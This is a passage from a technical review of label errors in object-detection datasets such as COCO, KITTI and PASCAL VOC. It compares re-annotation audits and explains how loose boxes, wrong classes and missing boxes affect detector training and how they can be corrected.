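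Some classes have fewer boxes in the new count. In COCO, televisions fell from 288 to 172 and hot dogs from 127 to 54. Penquitt and colleagues attribute such drops to ambiguous objects and inconsistent criteria in the original labels. The new count also leaves out any box for which no class wins a majority, so the lost boxes weren't necessarily all wrong.

Annotators sometimes disagree about whether an object is visible, even when they are told what to look for. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), which introduces a dataset of outlined objects in kitchen videos, gave five annotators the same 186 images and a list of 1,422 objects that might be in them. All five outlined 940 of the objects and agreed that another 295 were not visible. They split over the remaining 187 (13%), including 38 that only one annotator outlined.

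An omission by a single annotator can therefore be either a mistake or a defensible judgement about a barely visible object. If re-annotators are told to mark everything doubtful, as they were in the 2026 re-annotation, many of those judgements will be counted as missing labels.

### How the rules change the count

KITTI shows how much depends on the rules. Its original annotators left "don't care" regions in which they boxed nothing, usually because the objects were far away or hard to separate. The 2026 annotators boxed objects there as well. Leaving these regions out, and then the smallest objects, shrinks the number of missing labels dramatically:

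| Objects that count | Missing labels | Share of original boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All objects | 22,710 | 57.4% |
| Outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| Outside them and at least 25 pixels tall | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Outside them and at least 40 pixels tall | 545 | 1.4% |
| As above, with at least 80% of the votes | 397 | 1.0% |

All five figures describe the same images and the same two sets of boxes. The first indicates how many real vehicles and people have no box. The second is a fairer measure of how well KITTI's annotators followed their own rules. The last covers only mistakes that almost anyone would recognise.

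The type of object also matters. Cars account for about three quarters of KITTI's net increase. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier project by the same group, annotators relabelled only KITTI's pedestrians. Experts then searched 200 random images and found two cases in which a pedestrian was arguably still missing. The 2026 labels, by contrast, missed 11.6% of objects across seven classes. The two audits also differ in other ways, but they suggest that a re-annotation can be nearly complete for one class and still leave gaps in others.

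Group regions have a similar effect in other datasets. Cityscapes has separate labels for groups of people and groups of bicycles, but the 2026 comparison leaves them out, so a bicycle inside a labelled group can count as newly found. According to *The Open Images Dataset V4*, group boxes make up about 6% of the training boxes in Open Images, compared with 1.2% in COCO.

The original instructions would settle many of these cases, but they are not always available. Penquitt and colleagues closely followed the official guidelines for VOC and Cityscapes. They found no explicit labelling policy for COCO or KITTI, so they wrote their own after studying the existing boxes. Some of the "errors" in those two datasets may therefore be differences between the old and new rules.

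### A puzzle in the COCO figures

The 40% increase in COCO's boxes is inconsistent with the expert audit's finding that the dataset's original labels missed only 13.1% of the objects.

If the miss rates are right, they predict how much the number of boxes should grow:

expected growth = (1 − new miss rate) / (1 − old miss rate) − 1

For COCO this gives 0.939 / 0.869 − 1, or about 8%. The formula assumes that neither set contains many spurious boxes, so it is only approximate. It still comes much closer for the other datasets:

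| Dataset | Growth implied by the miss rates | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 51% | 60% |
| PASCAL VOC | 11% | 9% |
| Cityscapes, validation images | 8% | 2% |
| COCO | 8% | 40% |

The experts also counted fewer objects per COCO image than the new labels contain. They found 4,666 objects in their 600 COCO images, or 7.8 per image, while the new labels average 10.3 boxes per COCO image. Experts who count every visible object should find more objects than the labels contain, as they did in the other three datasets.

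Crowd regions are the most likely explanation. The paper's appendix attributes a substantial proportion of COCO's missing labels to them, because the new annotators boxed people and fruit individually where the original workers had marked a crowd. If the experts treated everything inside a crowd region as already labelled, those objects would be absent from the audit but present in the box count. The classes with the largest gains fit this explanation. But Penquitt and colleagues write that the experts considered all visible objects, and describe no exception for crowd regions.

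The gap may be partly due to chance, because a few photographs of market stalls or bookshelves can contain hundreds of objects, and a sample of 600 images might include too few such photographs. The new labels may also contain duplicates and other extra boxes, which an audit of missing objects would not detect. No one has tested any of this, so the gap remains unexplained.

The 40% is the increase over the original number of boxes, not the share of objects that the original labels missed. If every new box is correct, the 14,706 additional boxes are 29% of the new total. Allowing for the 6.1% of objects that the new labels still miss, the original labels would have missed about a third of all objects. COCO's true miss rate therefore lies between 13% and about 33%, depending largely on how one treats crowds.

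### Two other recounts of COCO

Two earlier teams also relabelled COCO, and they arrived at different totals:

| Labels | Images | Original instances | New instances | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 re-annotation | Validation | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40% |
| COCO-ReM | Validation | 36,781 | 40,689 | +11% |
| COCO-ReM | Training | 860,001 | 1,093,027 | +27% |
| Sama-COCO | Training and validation | 896,782 | 1,115,464 | +24% |

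Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) introduced COCO-ReM, short for "refined masks", in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*. They relied mainly on software and existing labels. To redraw COCO's coarse outlines, they used the Segment Anything Model, which outlines an object when given a point or a box. They then inspected every redrawn outline in the validation set and repaired nearly 900 by hand.

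Next, they used LVIS, a later labelling of the same photographs, to look for objects missing from COCO. Where LVIS had more instances of a class in an image than COCO, they replaced COCO's instances with those from LVIS, except in cases flagged as incomplete in LVIS. Not every class was checked in every image for LVIS, so they also ran detectors trained on LVIS over the validation images. They inspected about 2,500 confident detections and kept 1,056. Finally, they removed near-duplicates and marked about 100 outlines that covered several objects as crowds.

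This method adds far fewer boxes than a new search of every image would. It can find an object only if LVIS's annotators or a detector had already found it, and it leaves crowd regions in place. It gives 8.1 instances per validation image, close to the 7.8 objects that the experts counted in the 2026 audit. That similarity is some evidence that the experts treated crowds as already labelled. Singh and colleagues did not check the training labels by hand, so the 27% increase in those labels is less reliable than the validation figure.

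Sama, a company that sells labelling services, produced Sama-COCO. In *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023) report that up to 500 annotators at a time went through COCO's training and validation images. The annotators started from the existing outlines, which they could keep, change or delete, and quality specialists sent poor work back.

*Re-Annotating MS-COCO, an Exploration of Pixel Tolerance* (Pasquero and Zimmermann, 2023) reports that annotators applied simple instructions inconsistently. They were supposed to outline up to 75 instances of a class in an image and mark the rest as a crowd, but some carried on past 75, and the company changed the limit during the project to control costs. Annotators were also told to ignore objects under 10 pixels in width or height. Some took this to mean they should delete COCO's existing labels for such objects, while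 others left those labels in place.

Sama-COCO therefore has many more small and medium-sized objects than COCO but far fewer tiny ones. It has more instances in 47 of the 80 classes and the same number or fewer in the other 33. It also has many more crowd regions, partly because annotators split large ones into smaller pieces. Zimmermann and colleagues say their labels are neither better nor worse than COCO's and treat many differences as a matter of style.

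All three recounts found many objects in COCO without boxes. Their counts differ because each project used different rules for crowds and tiny objects and searched differently.

### Earlier checks of Open Images and COCO

Older audits also found missing boxes. In 2018, *The Open Images Dataset V4* reported an audit in which two experts looked at 100 random images with their boxes drawn on top and noted every object of the 600 listed classes that had no box.

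Open Images is especially prone to missing whole classes because of how Google chose which classes to label in each image. A classifier suggested classes, people confirmed or rejected them, and annotators then drew boxes only for the confirmed ones. If the classifier didn't suggest "lamp" for an image, any lamps in it were left without boxes.

The experts found that the confirmed classes covered 43% of the classes actually present. Leaving out very small or mostly hidden objects raised the figure to 59%. For COCO, the paper cites an estimate of 83%, but COCO has far fewer classes to check. These are shares of classes, so they do not directly measure the share of objects without a box.

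In a separate check of more than 26,000 boxes, an expert found that annotators had boxed 98.2% of the instances of confirmed classes. Most missing boxes therefore resulted from omissions in the software's list of suggested classes, and few from annotators overlooking objects. The next version of the dataset had about 50% more boxes in its validation and test images.

In 2020, Bolya and colleagues ran the detector Mask R-CNN on COCO and examined its most confident apparent errors by hand. Bad labels explained 50 of the 100 most confident detections that seemed to show only background, and 30 of the 100 most confident detections whose edges seemed badly placed. Some labels were plainly wrong, such as boxes that were too big or crowds that nobody had marked as crowds. COCO's rules didn't settle other cases, such as whether a mannequin is a person or whether a cat's reflection is a cat.

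These figures show that when a confident detection contradicts a COCO label, the label is often wrong. They don't give COCO's overall rate of label errors, because a detector's most confident errors are far from a random sample.

### How closely two people's boxes agree

Whether a box counts as loose depends on how precisely people can draw one. The best evidence of that precision comes from having a second person box the same object without seeing the first box. *The Open Images Dataset V4* reports this test for 50,000 boxes that annotators had drawn by extreme clicking. The two boxes had an average IoU of 0.87, close to the 0.88 for the redrawn PASCAL VOC boxes.

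An IoU of 0.87 is a small disagreement on a large object. For example, two people reach it if one draws a box 100 pixels square and the other draws it three to four pixels tighter on every side. On an object 20 pixels across, they would have to agree to within one pixel to reach the same IoU.

About 10% of the Open Images training boxes came from a detector, and people only accepted or rejected them. These boxes were less precise than the hand-drawn ones. When annotators redrew a sample of them by hand, the average IoU between the original and redrawn boxes was 0.77.

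Recent projects report similar levels of agreement for objects with clear edges. For *TargetFinder* (2026), a dataset of buttons and other controls on computer screens, three annotators relabelled 15 images. Their boxes had an average IoU of 0.89 with those of the main annotator. This average excludes pairs with an IoU below 0.5, so it slightly overstates the agreement.

Agreement is worse when it isn't clear where an object ends. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset about how children work together, two annotators boxed faces and hands. Their average IoU was 0.89 for children's faces but 0.66 for their left hands and 0.69 for their right hands. Over all classes, about 15% of the matched pairs had an IoU below 0.5, so one annotator's box would count as a miss when scored against the other's, even under VOC's lenient rule.

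In ordinary photographs, two careful annotators' boxes for the same object therefore usually have an IoU of about 0.87 to 0.89. The 2026 re-annotation counted a box as loose only when the IoU was 0.5 or lower, so most of the boxes it flagged differ by far more than this normal variation.

### Wrong classes and the influence of suggestions

In the 2026 comparison, the classes differed for less than 1% of the original boxes in three datasets and for 2.6% in KITTI, where a van is easy to mistake for a car or a truck. A manual check gave somewhat higher rates for COCO and Cityscapes. An expert checked 200 original labels from each dataset and found 6 that were certainly wrong in COCO, 5 in KITTI, 3 in Cityscapes and 1 in VOC. These samples are small, so the true rate in COCO could be from about 1% to 6%. The expert also counted some boxes that didn't show any listed class, which the automatic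 comparison would not have recorded as wrong classes.

Some objects are labelled twice. Singh and colleagues found 410 pairs of outlines in COCO's validation set that overlapped almost completely. Many of these pairs marked the same object with different classes, such as an armchair labelled as both a chair and a couch.

Most labels in a class can be wrong even when the average error rate is low. In the 2018 check of Open Images, 1.1% of all boxes had the wrong class, but the figure was 86% for boxes labelled "bidet", mostly because annotators confused bidets with toilets. It was 55% for boxes labelled "cello", mostly because annotators confused cellos with violins. The researchers attributed both confusions to cultural differences. More votes from the same group of annotators would probably not have corrected these errors.

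Suggestions can also make class labels look more certain than they are. In the 2026 re-annotation, each annotator saw a suggested class before voting. To measure the effect, Penquitt and colleagues took 1,000 objects from each dataset, or from each broad family of classes in COCO, and had 11 annotators classify them without any suggestion. This took about twice as long. The table gives the average share of votes for the class that the other annotators had seen as a suggestion:

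| Objects | With suggestion | Without suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 90.2% | 73.4% |
| PASCAL VOC | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| Cityscapes | 88.8% | 82.7% |
| COCO, people | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| KITTI | 86.8% | 88.6% |

The effect is strongest for kitchen items, where a cup can look much like a bowl, and absent for people. Suggestions seem to matter most when annotators are unsure.

This probably makes wrong classes look rarer than they are. If the person who placed the point mistook a bowl for a cup, as COCO's original worker had, the suggestion would encourage later annotators to agree, and the error would not show up in the comparison. The researchers reduced the bias by lowering the suggested class's share of the votes. This cut the excess from 16.8 to 7.2 percentage points for kitchen items and from 7.0 to 3.2 for VOC.

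## What loose boxes and wrong classes do to training

Small random errors in training boxes do little harm to a detector, because many of them cancel out. Consistent errors do more harm. In one experiment on COCO, boxes that were always slightly too large did nearly three times as much damage as boxes with random errors of the same size. Wrong class labels also do limited harm when they are rare and scattered, but if annotators regularly confuse two classes, the detector can learn to confuse them too.

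Most of the evidence comes from experiments between 2020 and 2024 in which researchers deliberately added errors to good labels. Many of these experiments used far larger errors than people normally make, so their most dramatic results don't apply to ordinary datasets.

### How a loose box enters training

Most detectors start from a large number of candidate regions, often called anchors, spread over the image. During training, a program assigns each candidate either to a labelled object or to the background. For a candidate assigned to an object, the detector has to learn the object's class and how far to move the candidate's edges to match the reference box. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Narrowing the Gap*, describe the total error that training tries to reduce. In simplified form it is

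loss = a × class errors (all candidates) + b × box errors (candidates assigned to an object)

where a and b set the balance between the two parts.

A loose box affects the box errors directly, because the program measures those errors from the box's misplaced edges. It also affects the class errors, because the program normally uses a candidate's IoU with the human box to decide whether the candidate counts as the object. In *Breast Mass Detection with Faster R-CNN* (Famouri, Morra and colleagues, 2021), for example, a candidate counts as the object if its IoU is above 0.5 and as background if it is below 0.3. The program ignores candidates in between.

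Suppose an object is 100 pixels square and an annotator draws a box 200 pixels square around it. A candidate that fits the object exactly has an IoU of only 0.25 with the annotator's box, so it counts as background. A candidate the same size as the annotator's box but shifted 60 pixels to the right has an IoU of 0.54 with it, so it counts as the object, although more than three quarters of its area is background. A tight box would have reversed both assignments.

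When Famouri and colleagues enlarged the human-drawn boxes on breast X-rays, up to eight times as many candidates counted as lesions.

### Why random errors partly cancel and habits do not

Suppose a detector trains on five similar cars, and the annotators put the right edge of the box −8, −3, 0, 2 and 9 pixels away from the true edge. Nothing in the images reveals which car has which error, so the best the detector can do is predict the same offset x for all five. The best value of x depends on how the loss measures errors:

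- With squared error, the loss is the sum of (x − error)². Its slope is zero when x equals the mean of the errors, which is 0 here.
- With absolute error, the loss is the sum of |x − error|. It falls as long as x moves towards the side with more of the errors, so it is lowest at the median, which is also 0 here.

The detector therefore learns the correct edge even though only one of the five labels is correct. If the last annotator is off by 59 pixels instead of 9, the mean moves from 0 to 10 pixels but the median stays at 0. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015, uses a loss that squares small errors and takes the absolute value of large ones, which limits the influence of such mistakes. Other detectors use losses based on IoU, for which the best prediction has no formula as simple as the mean or median.

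Now suppose that all five annotators also tend to draw the edge 6 pixels too far out. The errors become −2, 3, 6, 8 and 15, with a mean and median of 6. More labels from the same annotators would only make the detector place the edge more consistently in the wrong position.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that detectors don't learn to reproduce random errors. They added random errors to COCO's training boxes, trained a detector only on the altered boxes, and measured its loss during training against both the altered and the original boxes. The loss was always lower on the original boxes.

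However, the errors cancel only partly. A rare class may have too few similar examples for them to balance out. Errors in assigning candidates don't average to zero either, because a loose box can exclude good candidates whichever way it is shifted.

Wang and colleagues also compared random errors with habits. They trained FCOS, a detector that starts from points instead of candidate boxes, on three altered versions of COCO's training labels. The typical size of the error, measured as the root mean square, was 5% of the object's width or height in each version:

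| Training boxes | AP | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.5 | 57.3 |
| Random errors in both directions | 37.1 | 56.9 |
| Always too large | 34.6 | 56.6 |
| Always too small | 34.1 | 56.4 |

The habits lowered AP by about 4 points and AP50 by less than 1 point. The detector still found the objects but placed its boxes less accurately, and this lowered the scores because the test boxes did not share the habits. The average edge was off by only about 3.5% of the object's size. A box with all four edges off by that much has an IoU of 0.87 with the correct box, and two careful annotators typically agree no better than that.

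Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Smooth bounding box for object detection* that box errors often depend more on the annotator than on the image. This makes it possible to estimate an annotator's habitual error statistically and rescale the boxes to remove it. They report that such corrections improved accuracy for several detectors.

### Experiments with loosened boxes

In a typical experiment, researchers treat a dataset's existing labels as correct, alter the training boxes and test the detector on unaltered ones. Wang and colleagues moved each edge by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. *Robust Object Detection With Inaccurate Bounding Boxes* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead shifted each box's centre and changed its width and height. At 40% noise, for example, every change between −40% and +40% of the object's size was equally likely.

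| Data and detector | Noise | Original boxes | Altered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FCOS (AP) | Bell curve, 5% | 38.9 | 37.1 |
| COCO, FCOS (AP) | Bell curve, 10% | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN (AP) | Bell curve, 5% | 37.8 | 36.4 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN (AP) | Bell curve, 10% | 37.8 | 33.7 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN (AP) | Uniform, 20% | 37.9 | 30.4 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN (AP) | Uniform, 40% | 37.9 | 10.3 |
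| VOC, Faster R-CNN (AP50) | Uniform, 10% | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN (AP50) | Uniform, 40% | 77.2 | 42.5 |

The loss of AP grows faster than the noise. Doubling the bell-curve noise roughly tripled the loss, and raising uniform noise from 20% to 40% nearly quadrupled it. At moderate noise levels, most of the loss occurs at the stricter IoU thresholds. With 20% uniform noise on COCO, AP50 fell only from 58.1 to 54.3, while the score at a threshold of 0.75 fell from 40.9 to 31.4.

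In a breast X-ray study by Famouri and colleagues, the detector tolerated very loose boxes, which seems at first to contradict these results. They trained Faster R-CNN on 1,316 views of breast masses and enlarged the boxes by random amounts, up to about six times the original width and height. Moderate enlargement, which roughly doubled or tripled the width and height of a typical box, did little damage. At the highest level of enlargement, the detector found 65% of the masses at two false alarms per image, instead of 77%.

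The difference comes mostly from how detections were scored. A detection counted as right if its centre fell inside the reference box, because a radiologist mainly needs to know where to look. The detector had learned to draw enlarged boxes, which an IoU threshold would have penalised heavily. The enlarged training boxes also almost always kept their original centres, which made the task easier than it would be with boxes that people had placed carelessly.

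Famouri and colleagues then changed the rule for assigning candidates so that it used the distance between the centres as well as IoU. The detector's performance no longer fell noticeably, even with the largest boxes. They caution that this advantage might disappear if the centres were wrong too.

A bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Every human makes mistakes* (Michielsen, 2024), compared Faster R-CNN with YOLOv8, a newer and faster detector. Michielsen shifted and resized a growing share of VOC's training boxes by about 10%. With 40% of the boxes altered, YOLOv8 lost about 10% of its AP, and Faster R-CNN's loss was almost identical. At the strictest threshold, an IoU of 0.95, YOLOv8's score fell from 0.14 to 0.025 when half of the boxes were altered.

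Michielsen found losses of up to 35% on aerial photographs full of small objects and on a set of about 1,100 brain scans. He concluded that label errors do more harm when objects or datasets are small, but each of these results comes from a single run. Liu and colleagues found that errors proportional to an object's size affected objects of different sizes similarly. In Wang and colleagues' data, FCOS trained with 10% noise also lost about 13% of its AP on each of small, medium and large objects. Errors may still do more harm to the detection of small objects in practice if annotators' errors don't shrink fully in proportion to object size.

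### Experiments with wrong classes

Random errors in class labels also partly cancel. When similar-looking objects have different class labels, the usual training loss pushes the detector's probability for each class towards that class's share of the labels. If 40% of the dogs in VOC had a random wrong label, the detector would learn to give a dog a probability of about 0.6 for "dog" and about 0.02 for each of the other 19 classes. "Dog" would still be the top class by a wide margin, but with lower confidence than if the labels were correct.

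Labelling errors don't cancel out when annotators regularly confuse the same classes. In Open Images, annotators often drew boxes labelled "bidet" around toilets, so a detector trained on those boxes would learn that a bidet usually looks like a toilet.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*, tested random wrong classes and loose boxes together. They replaced the class of some training labels with a random one and moved each edge of every box by a uniformly random amount. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP50 on VOC:

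| Training boxes | No wrong classes | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2 | 72.9 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| Edges moved by up to 20% | 75.5 | 70.7 | 66.9 | 61.2 |
| Edges moved by up to 40% | 59.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.9 |

The percentages for classes and boxes measure different things. With 20% wrong classes, one label in five has the wrong class, but with 20% box noise, nearly every box is at least a little off. The table therefore can't be used to tell which kind of error is worse. It does show that the losses roughly add up. Having 40% wrong classes lowers the score by 8.9 points, 40% box noise lowers it by 18.9, and the two together lower it by 28.2.

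Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, tested five faults separately: wrong classes, classes from a different family (such as a traffic light labelled as a person), badly placed boxes, missing labels and spurious labels. They altered 10% or 30% of the labels in real traffic photographs, simulated traffic scenes and chest X-rays, and trained three detectors.

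On the traffic photographs, 10% wrong classes lowered the AP50 of one version of YOLOv3 from 0.43 to 0.39. With 10% badly placed boxes, another version fell from 0.44 to 0.43, a change within the margin of error. Spurious labels did the least damage of the five types of fault. When the researchers put only one fault in each of 10% or 30% of the images, they found no significant effect from any type. In the traffic photographs, one fault in each of 10% of the images amounts to only 1.4% of the labels.

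The program made the badly placed boxes by shrinking each one and moving it to a random position, often entirely off the object. This fault is closer to a missing label combined with a spurious one than to an ordinary loose box. It also led detectors to confuse different families of objects more often, though this barely showed in AP50.

Michielsen found that with half of VOC's training labels in the wrong class, YOLOv8 lost 12% of its AP and Faster R-CNN lost 48%. Several differences other than the detectors' designs could explain this gap. YOLOv8 had already trained on COCO, which includes all of VOC's classes, so it had seen many correctly labelled examples. Michielsen also gave it 100 passes through the images, while Faster R-CNN got ten passes and only one training run at each noise level. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Faster R-CNN lost only about a fifth of its AP50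 with 60% of the classes wrong.

### How realistic the injected errors are

Uniform noise of 20% to 40% is much worse than normal human error. Li and colleagues report that boxes with 40% noise had an average IoU of 0.45 with the originals. When Wang and colleagues had people redraw COCO boxes, the errors clustered near zero, whereas uniform noise makes a large error as likely as a small one.

Bell-curve noise of 5% is the closest match to careful work, because it gives an average IoU of about 0.86 with the original box, which is roughly how closely two careful annotators agree. It lowered AP by 1.8 points for FCOS and 1.4 for Faster R-CNN. The original COCO boxes already contain errors, so these drops show the effect of adding more noise. Removing all the existing noise could raise AP by a different amount.

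Wang and colleagues also tested real human errors. They had people redraw about 90,000 boxes on 12,000 COCO images, requiring only that another person could tell which object each box was for. The annotators used COCO's labels to know which objects to box, so only the edges differed. FCOS reached an AP of 21.2 when trained on the rough boxes and 22.8 when trained on COCO's own. Faster R-CNN reached 21.8 and 23.3, respectively.

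The rough boxes took 364 hours. In about the same time, annotators could draw careful boxes on only 8,000 images, and FCOS trained on those reached an AP of 19.8. A team with a fixed budget can therefore do better with rough boxes on more images than with careful boxes on fewer, at least when the dataset is small.

Real datasets can also contain mostly good boxes and a minority of very bad ones. For example, about 20% of the boxes were inaccurate in the first version of a wheat photograph dataset that Liu and colleagues used. The organisers later corrected those boxes. Faster R-CNN scored 0.509 on the test images after training on the first version and 0.511 after training on the corrected one. The gap was larger on the validation images, where the scores were 0.608 and 0.632 respectively.

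These results suggest that ordinary random looseness in boxes lowers AP by a point or two and rarely stops a detector from finding objects. *FMG-Det* (2025), which presents a method for correcting boxes, also reports that correction is hardly needed at low noise levels. Errors that annotators make out of habit are a greater concern, but most experiments leave them out because they sample each error independently.

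It isn't clear how well these figures apply to the newest detectors. The experiments above used FCOS, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and versions of YOLO, but many current detectors use transformers. Those in the DETR family normally pair each label with a single prediction instead of applying an IoU threshold to many candidates. This may reduce the damage to class learning, but the detector is still trained to reproduce the misplaced edges.

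Some transformer detectors are deliberately trained with shifted boxes. *HDINO* (2026) introduces an open-vocabulary detector that receives randomly shifted copies of each reference box during training and learns to move them back. This teaches it to recover from a bad starting guess, but does not help when the reference box itself is wrong.

### Correcting boxes with a teacher detector

A detector trained on loose boxes often places boxes more accurately than the annotators did, because the annotators' random errors partly cancel out during training. Teacher-student correction uses such a detector, called the teacher, to correct the labels used to train a second detector, the student.

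In Wang and colleagues' version, the teacher trains on the loose boxes and then stays fixed. For each labelled object, a program collects the teacher's predictions and gives each one a weight. The weight is high if the prediction overlaps the human box well and gives a high probability to the labelled class. Each edge of the corrected box is a weighted average:

corrected edge = (human edge + sum of weight × predicted edge) / (1 + sum of weights)

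Suppose the left edge of a car is at 100 pixels and the annotator put it at 110. The teacher predicts 101, 99 and 103, with weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The corrected edge is (110 + 201.6) / 3 = 103.9, so the error falls from 10 pixels to about 4.

Using a separate teacher matters, because when one detector corrected its own labels during training, the boxes kept improving but its final AP did not.

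Bernhard and Schubert (2022), in *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations*, let the teacher improve during training. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a detector on the loose boxes, and make two copies of it, a teacher and a student.
2. Run the teacher on a training image. Assign each predicted box to the nearest labelled object of the same class, and ignore predictions too far from the human box.
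3. Replace each human box with the average of its assigned predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. Repeat the assignment with the new boxes until they stop changing.
4. Train the student on the corrected boxes, using a version of the image with altered colours and brightness.
5. Move the teacher's internal numbers slightly towards the student's, and continue with the next images.

In the last step, each of the teacher's weights becomes α × its current value + (1 − α) × the student's corresponding weight. For VOC, α was 0.9996, so the teacher changed very slowly and one bad batch of corrections had little effect on it.

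On VOC with box edges moved by up to 40%, this method raised AP50 from 58.8 to 77.3, compared with 80.8 for the original boxes. It uses the human box only to select predictions, whereas Wang and colleagues also include it in the average. Using the box only for selection is an advantage when the human boxes are very poor.

Neither version can reliably remove an error that annotators share, because the teacher model learns it too. When Wang and colleagues applied their correction to boxes that were always too large, AP rose only from 34.6 to 35.1, compared with 38.5 for training on the original boxes.

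### Treating each box as a bag of candidates

Liu and colleagues started from the observation that loose boxes harm a detector's ability to place edges much more than its ability to recognise classes. Their method, OA-MIL, therefore uses the classifier to choose better boxes. It is a form of multiple instance learning, in which a label applies to a "bag" of examples and only some of them need to fit it. Here the bag holds the candidate boxes for one object:

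1. Collect the candidates that the program has assigned to a human box.
2. Pick the candidate to which the classifier gives the highest score for the labelled class.
3. Blend that candidate with the human box, and use the result as the training target.
4. Let the detector refine the candidates several times, which produces further bags with better boxes to choose from.
5. Train the classifier to give a high score to at least one candidate in each bag, and train the detector on the blended box.

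The blend depends on the classifier's score s:

target = w × best candidate + (1 − w) × human box, where w is the smaller of s^7.5 and 0.85

At a score of 0.7, the candidate gets a weight of only 0.07, so the human box dominates early in training, when the classifier's scores are still low. At 0.95, the weight is 0.68. The weight is capped at 0.85, so the human box always has some influence.

The method can still fail on small or overlapping objects. A classifier may also give a higher score to a box around a dog's head than to one around the whole dog, because the head is enough to identify the dog.

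The table compares what each method recovered. Li and colleagues' method, in the last row, corrects classes as well as boxes. It uses two classifiers, moves each box towards where both predict an object, and then averages their class predictions with the human label.

| Method and data | Noise | Altered labels | With correction | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, COCO, FCOS (AP) | Bell curve, 10% | 33.6 | 35.6 | 38.9 |
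| Wang and colleagues, COCO, Faster R-CNN (AP) | Bell curve, 10% | 33.7 | 35.1 | 37.8 |
| Bernhard and Schubert, VOC (AP50) | Uniform, 20% | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| Bernhard and Schubert, VOC (AP50) | Uniform, 40% | 58.8 | 77.3 | 80.8 |
| OA-MIL, VOC, Faster R-CNN (AP50) | Uniform, 40% | 42.5 | 63.8 | 77.2 |
| OA-MIL, COCO, Faster R-CNN (AP) | Uniform, 20% | 30.4 | 32.1 | 37.9 |
| OA-MIL, COCO, Faster R-CNN (AP) | Uniform, 40% | 10.3 | 18.6 | 37.9 |
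| Li and colleagues, VOC (AP50) | Uniform, 40%, and 40% wrong classes | 50.0 | 69.1 | 78.2 |

The largest gains were measured on unrealistically bad labels and mostly in AP50, which counts boxes with somewhat imprecise edges as correct. Wang and colleagues' correction raised FCOS's AP by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on boxes that people had actually drawn roughly. Some of the gains may also have little to do with repairing labels, since Li and colleagues' method raised AP50 from 78.2 to 80.1 on VOC's original labels, and OA-MIL also improved results on the corrected wheat labels.

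An older approach, co-teaching, trains two networks side by side, and each picks the labels that look most reliable and passes them to the other. It works better for wrong classes than for loose boxes. In Li and colleagues' tests, it raised AP50 from 69.3 to 74.1 with 40% wrong classes, but only from 59.3 to 60.6 with 40% box noise, because nearly every box was off and there were few good ones to pick. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) applies co-teaching to labels from vision-language models.

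*FMG-Det* takes its corrections from models trained on other data. The Segment Anything Model proposes new boxes from the human ones, and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, helps to choose among them. The detector then learns how much weight to give the new box and the human one. Because these models never trained on the annotators' boxes, they could in principle correct consistent errors in those boxes that a teacher detector would copy.

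## What missing boxes do to training

A missing label removes a training example and normally also trains the detector to treat the object as background. Detectors still perform fairly well when the omissions are random. Removing 20% to 30% of PASCAL VOC's training boxes at random lowers AP50 by roughly 3 to 5 points. Repeated omissions of the same type of object, such as small or distant people, are harder to overcome because the detector can learn to treat all such objects as background.

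### The loss for an object without a box

For each candidate region, a detector estimates the probability p that the region contains an object of a given class. Training usually measures the error with the cross-entropy loss:

- loss = −ln(p) if the labels mark the region as the object
- loss = −ln(1 − p) if the labels leave it as background

Suppose the detector gives a real dog a probability of 0.9. The loss is −ln(0.9) = 0.11 if the dog has a box and −ln(0.1) = 2.30 if it doesn't, about 22 times as much for the same correct answer. When the box is missing, training lowers the probability for this dog. The detector uses the same weights for every image, so the probability for other dogs tends to fall too.

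In *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) removed 10% of PASCAL VOC's boxes and checked whether the detector found each object just before and just after it trained on that object's image. The detection rate for unlabelled objects dipped after each such step, then recovered as the detector trained on labelled examples in other images. In one photograph, only a sofa had a box. The detector repeatedly found two monitors and a chair as well, but stopped detecting them each time it trained on that photograph.

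Many detectors use a variant called focal loss, which makes the problem worse. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability that the detector gives to the answer in the labels. This reduces the influence of easy regions, such as plain sky, which would otherwise swamp the rare objects. With γ = 2, a common choice, and leaving out a constant that balances objects against background, the dog's loss changes as follows:

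| Dog with p = 0.9 | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Has a box | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Has no box | 2.30 | 1.87 |

With focal loss, the unlabelled dog counts about 1,800 times as much as the labelled one. Focal loss gives more weight to examples with large errors on the assumption that they are difficult and worth learning from, but here the error is in the label. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (Wu, Bodla and colleagues, 2018) raises the same objection to hard example mining, which selects the regions with the largest losses for training and therefore tends to select unlabelled objects.

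### Random gaps lower confidence, selective gaps change the ranking

Random gaps affect a detector's scores much as random wrong classes do. When 30% of the dogs lack a box at random, the average loss for a dog is

L(p) = −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

If 70% of dogs have a box, the average cross-entropy loss for a dog scored p has slope −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. The best-fitting score is therefore the share of dogs that have a box. With focal loss at γ = 2, the best-fitting score is lower, about 0.58.

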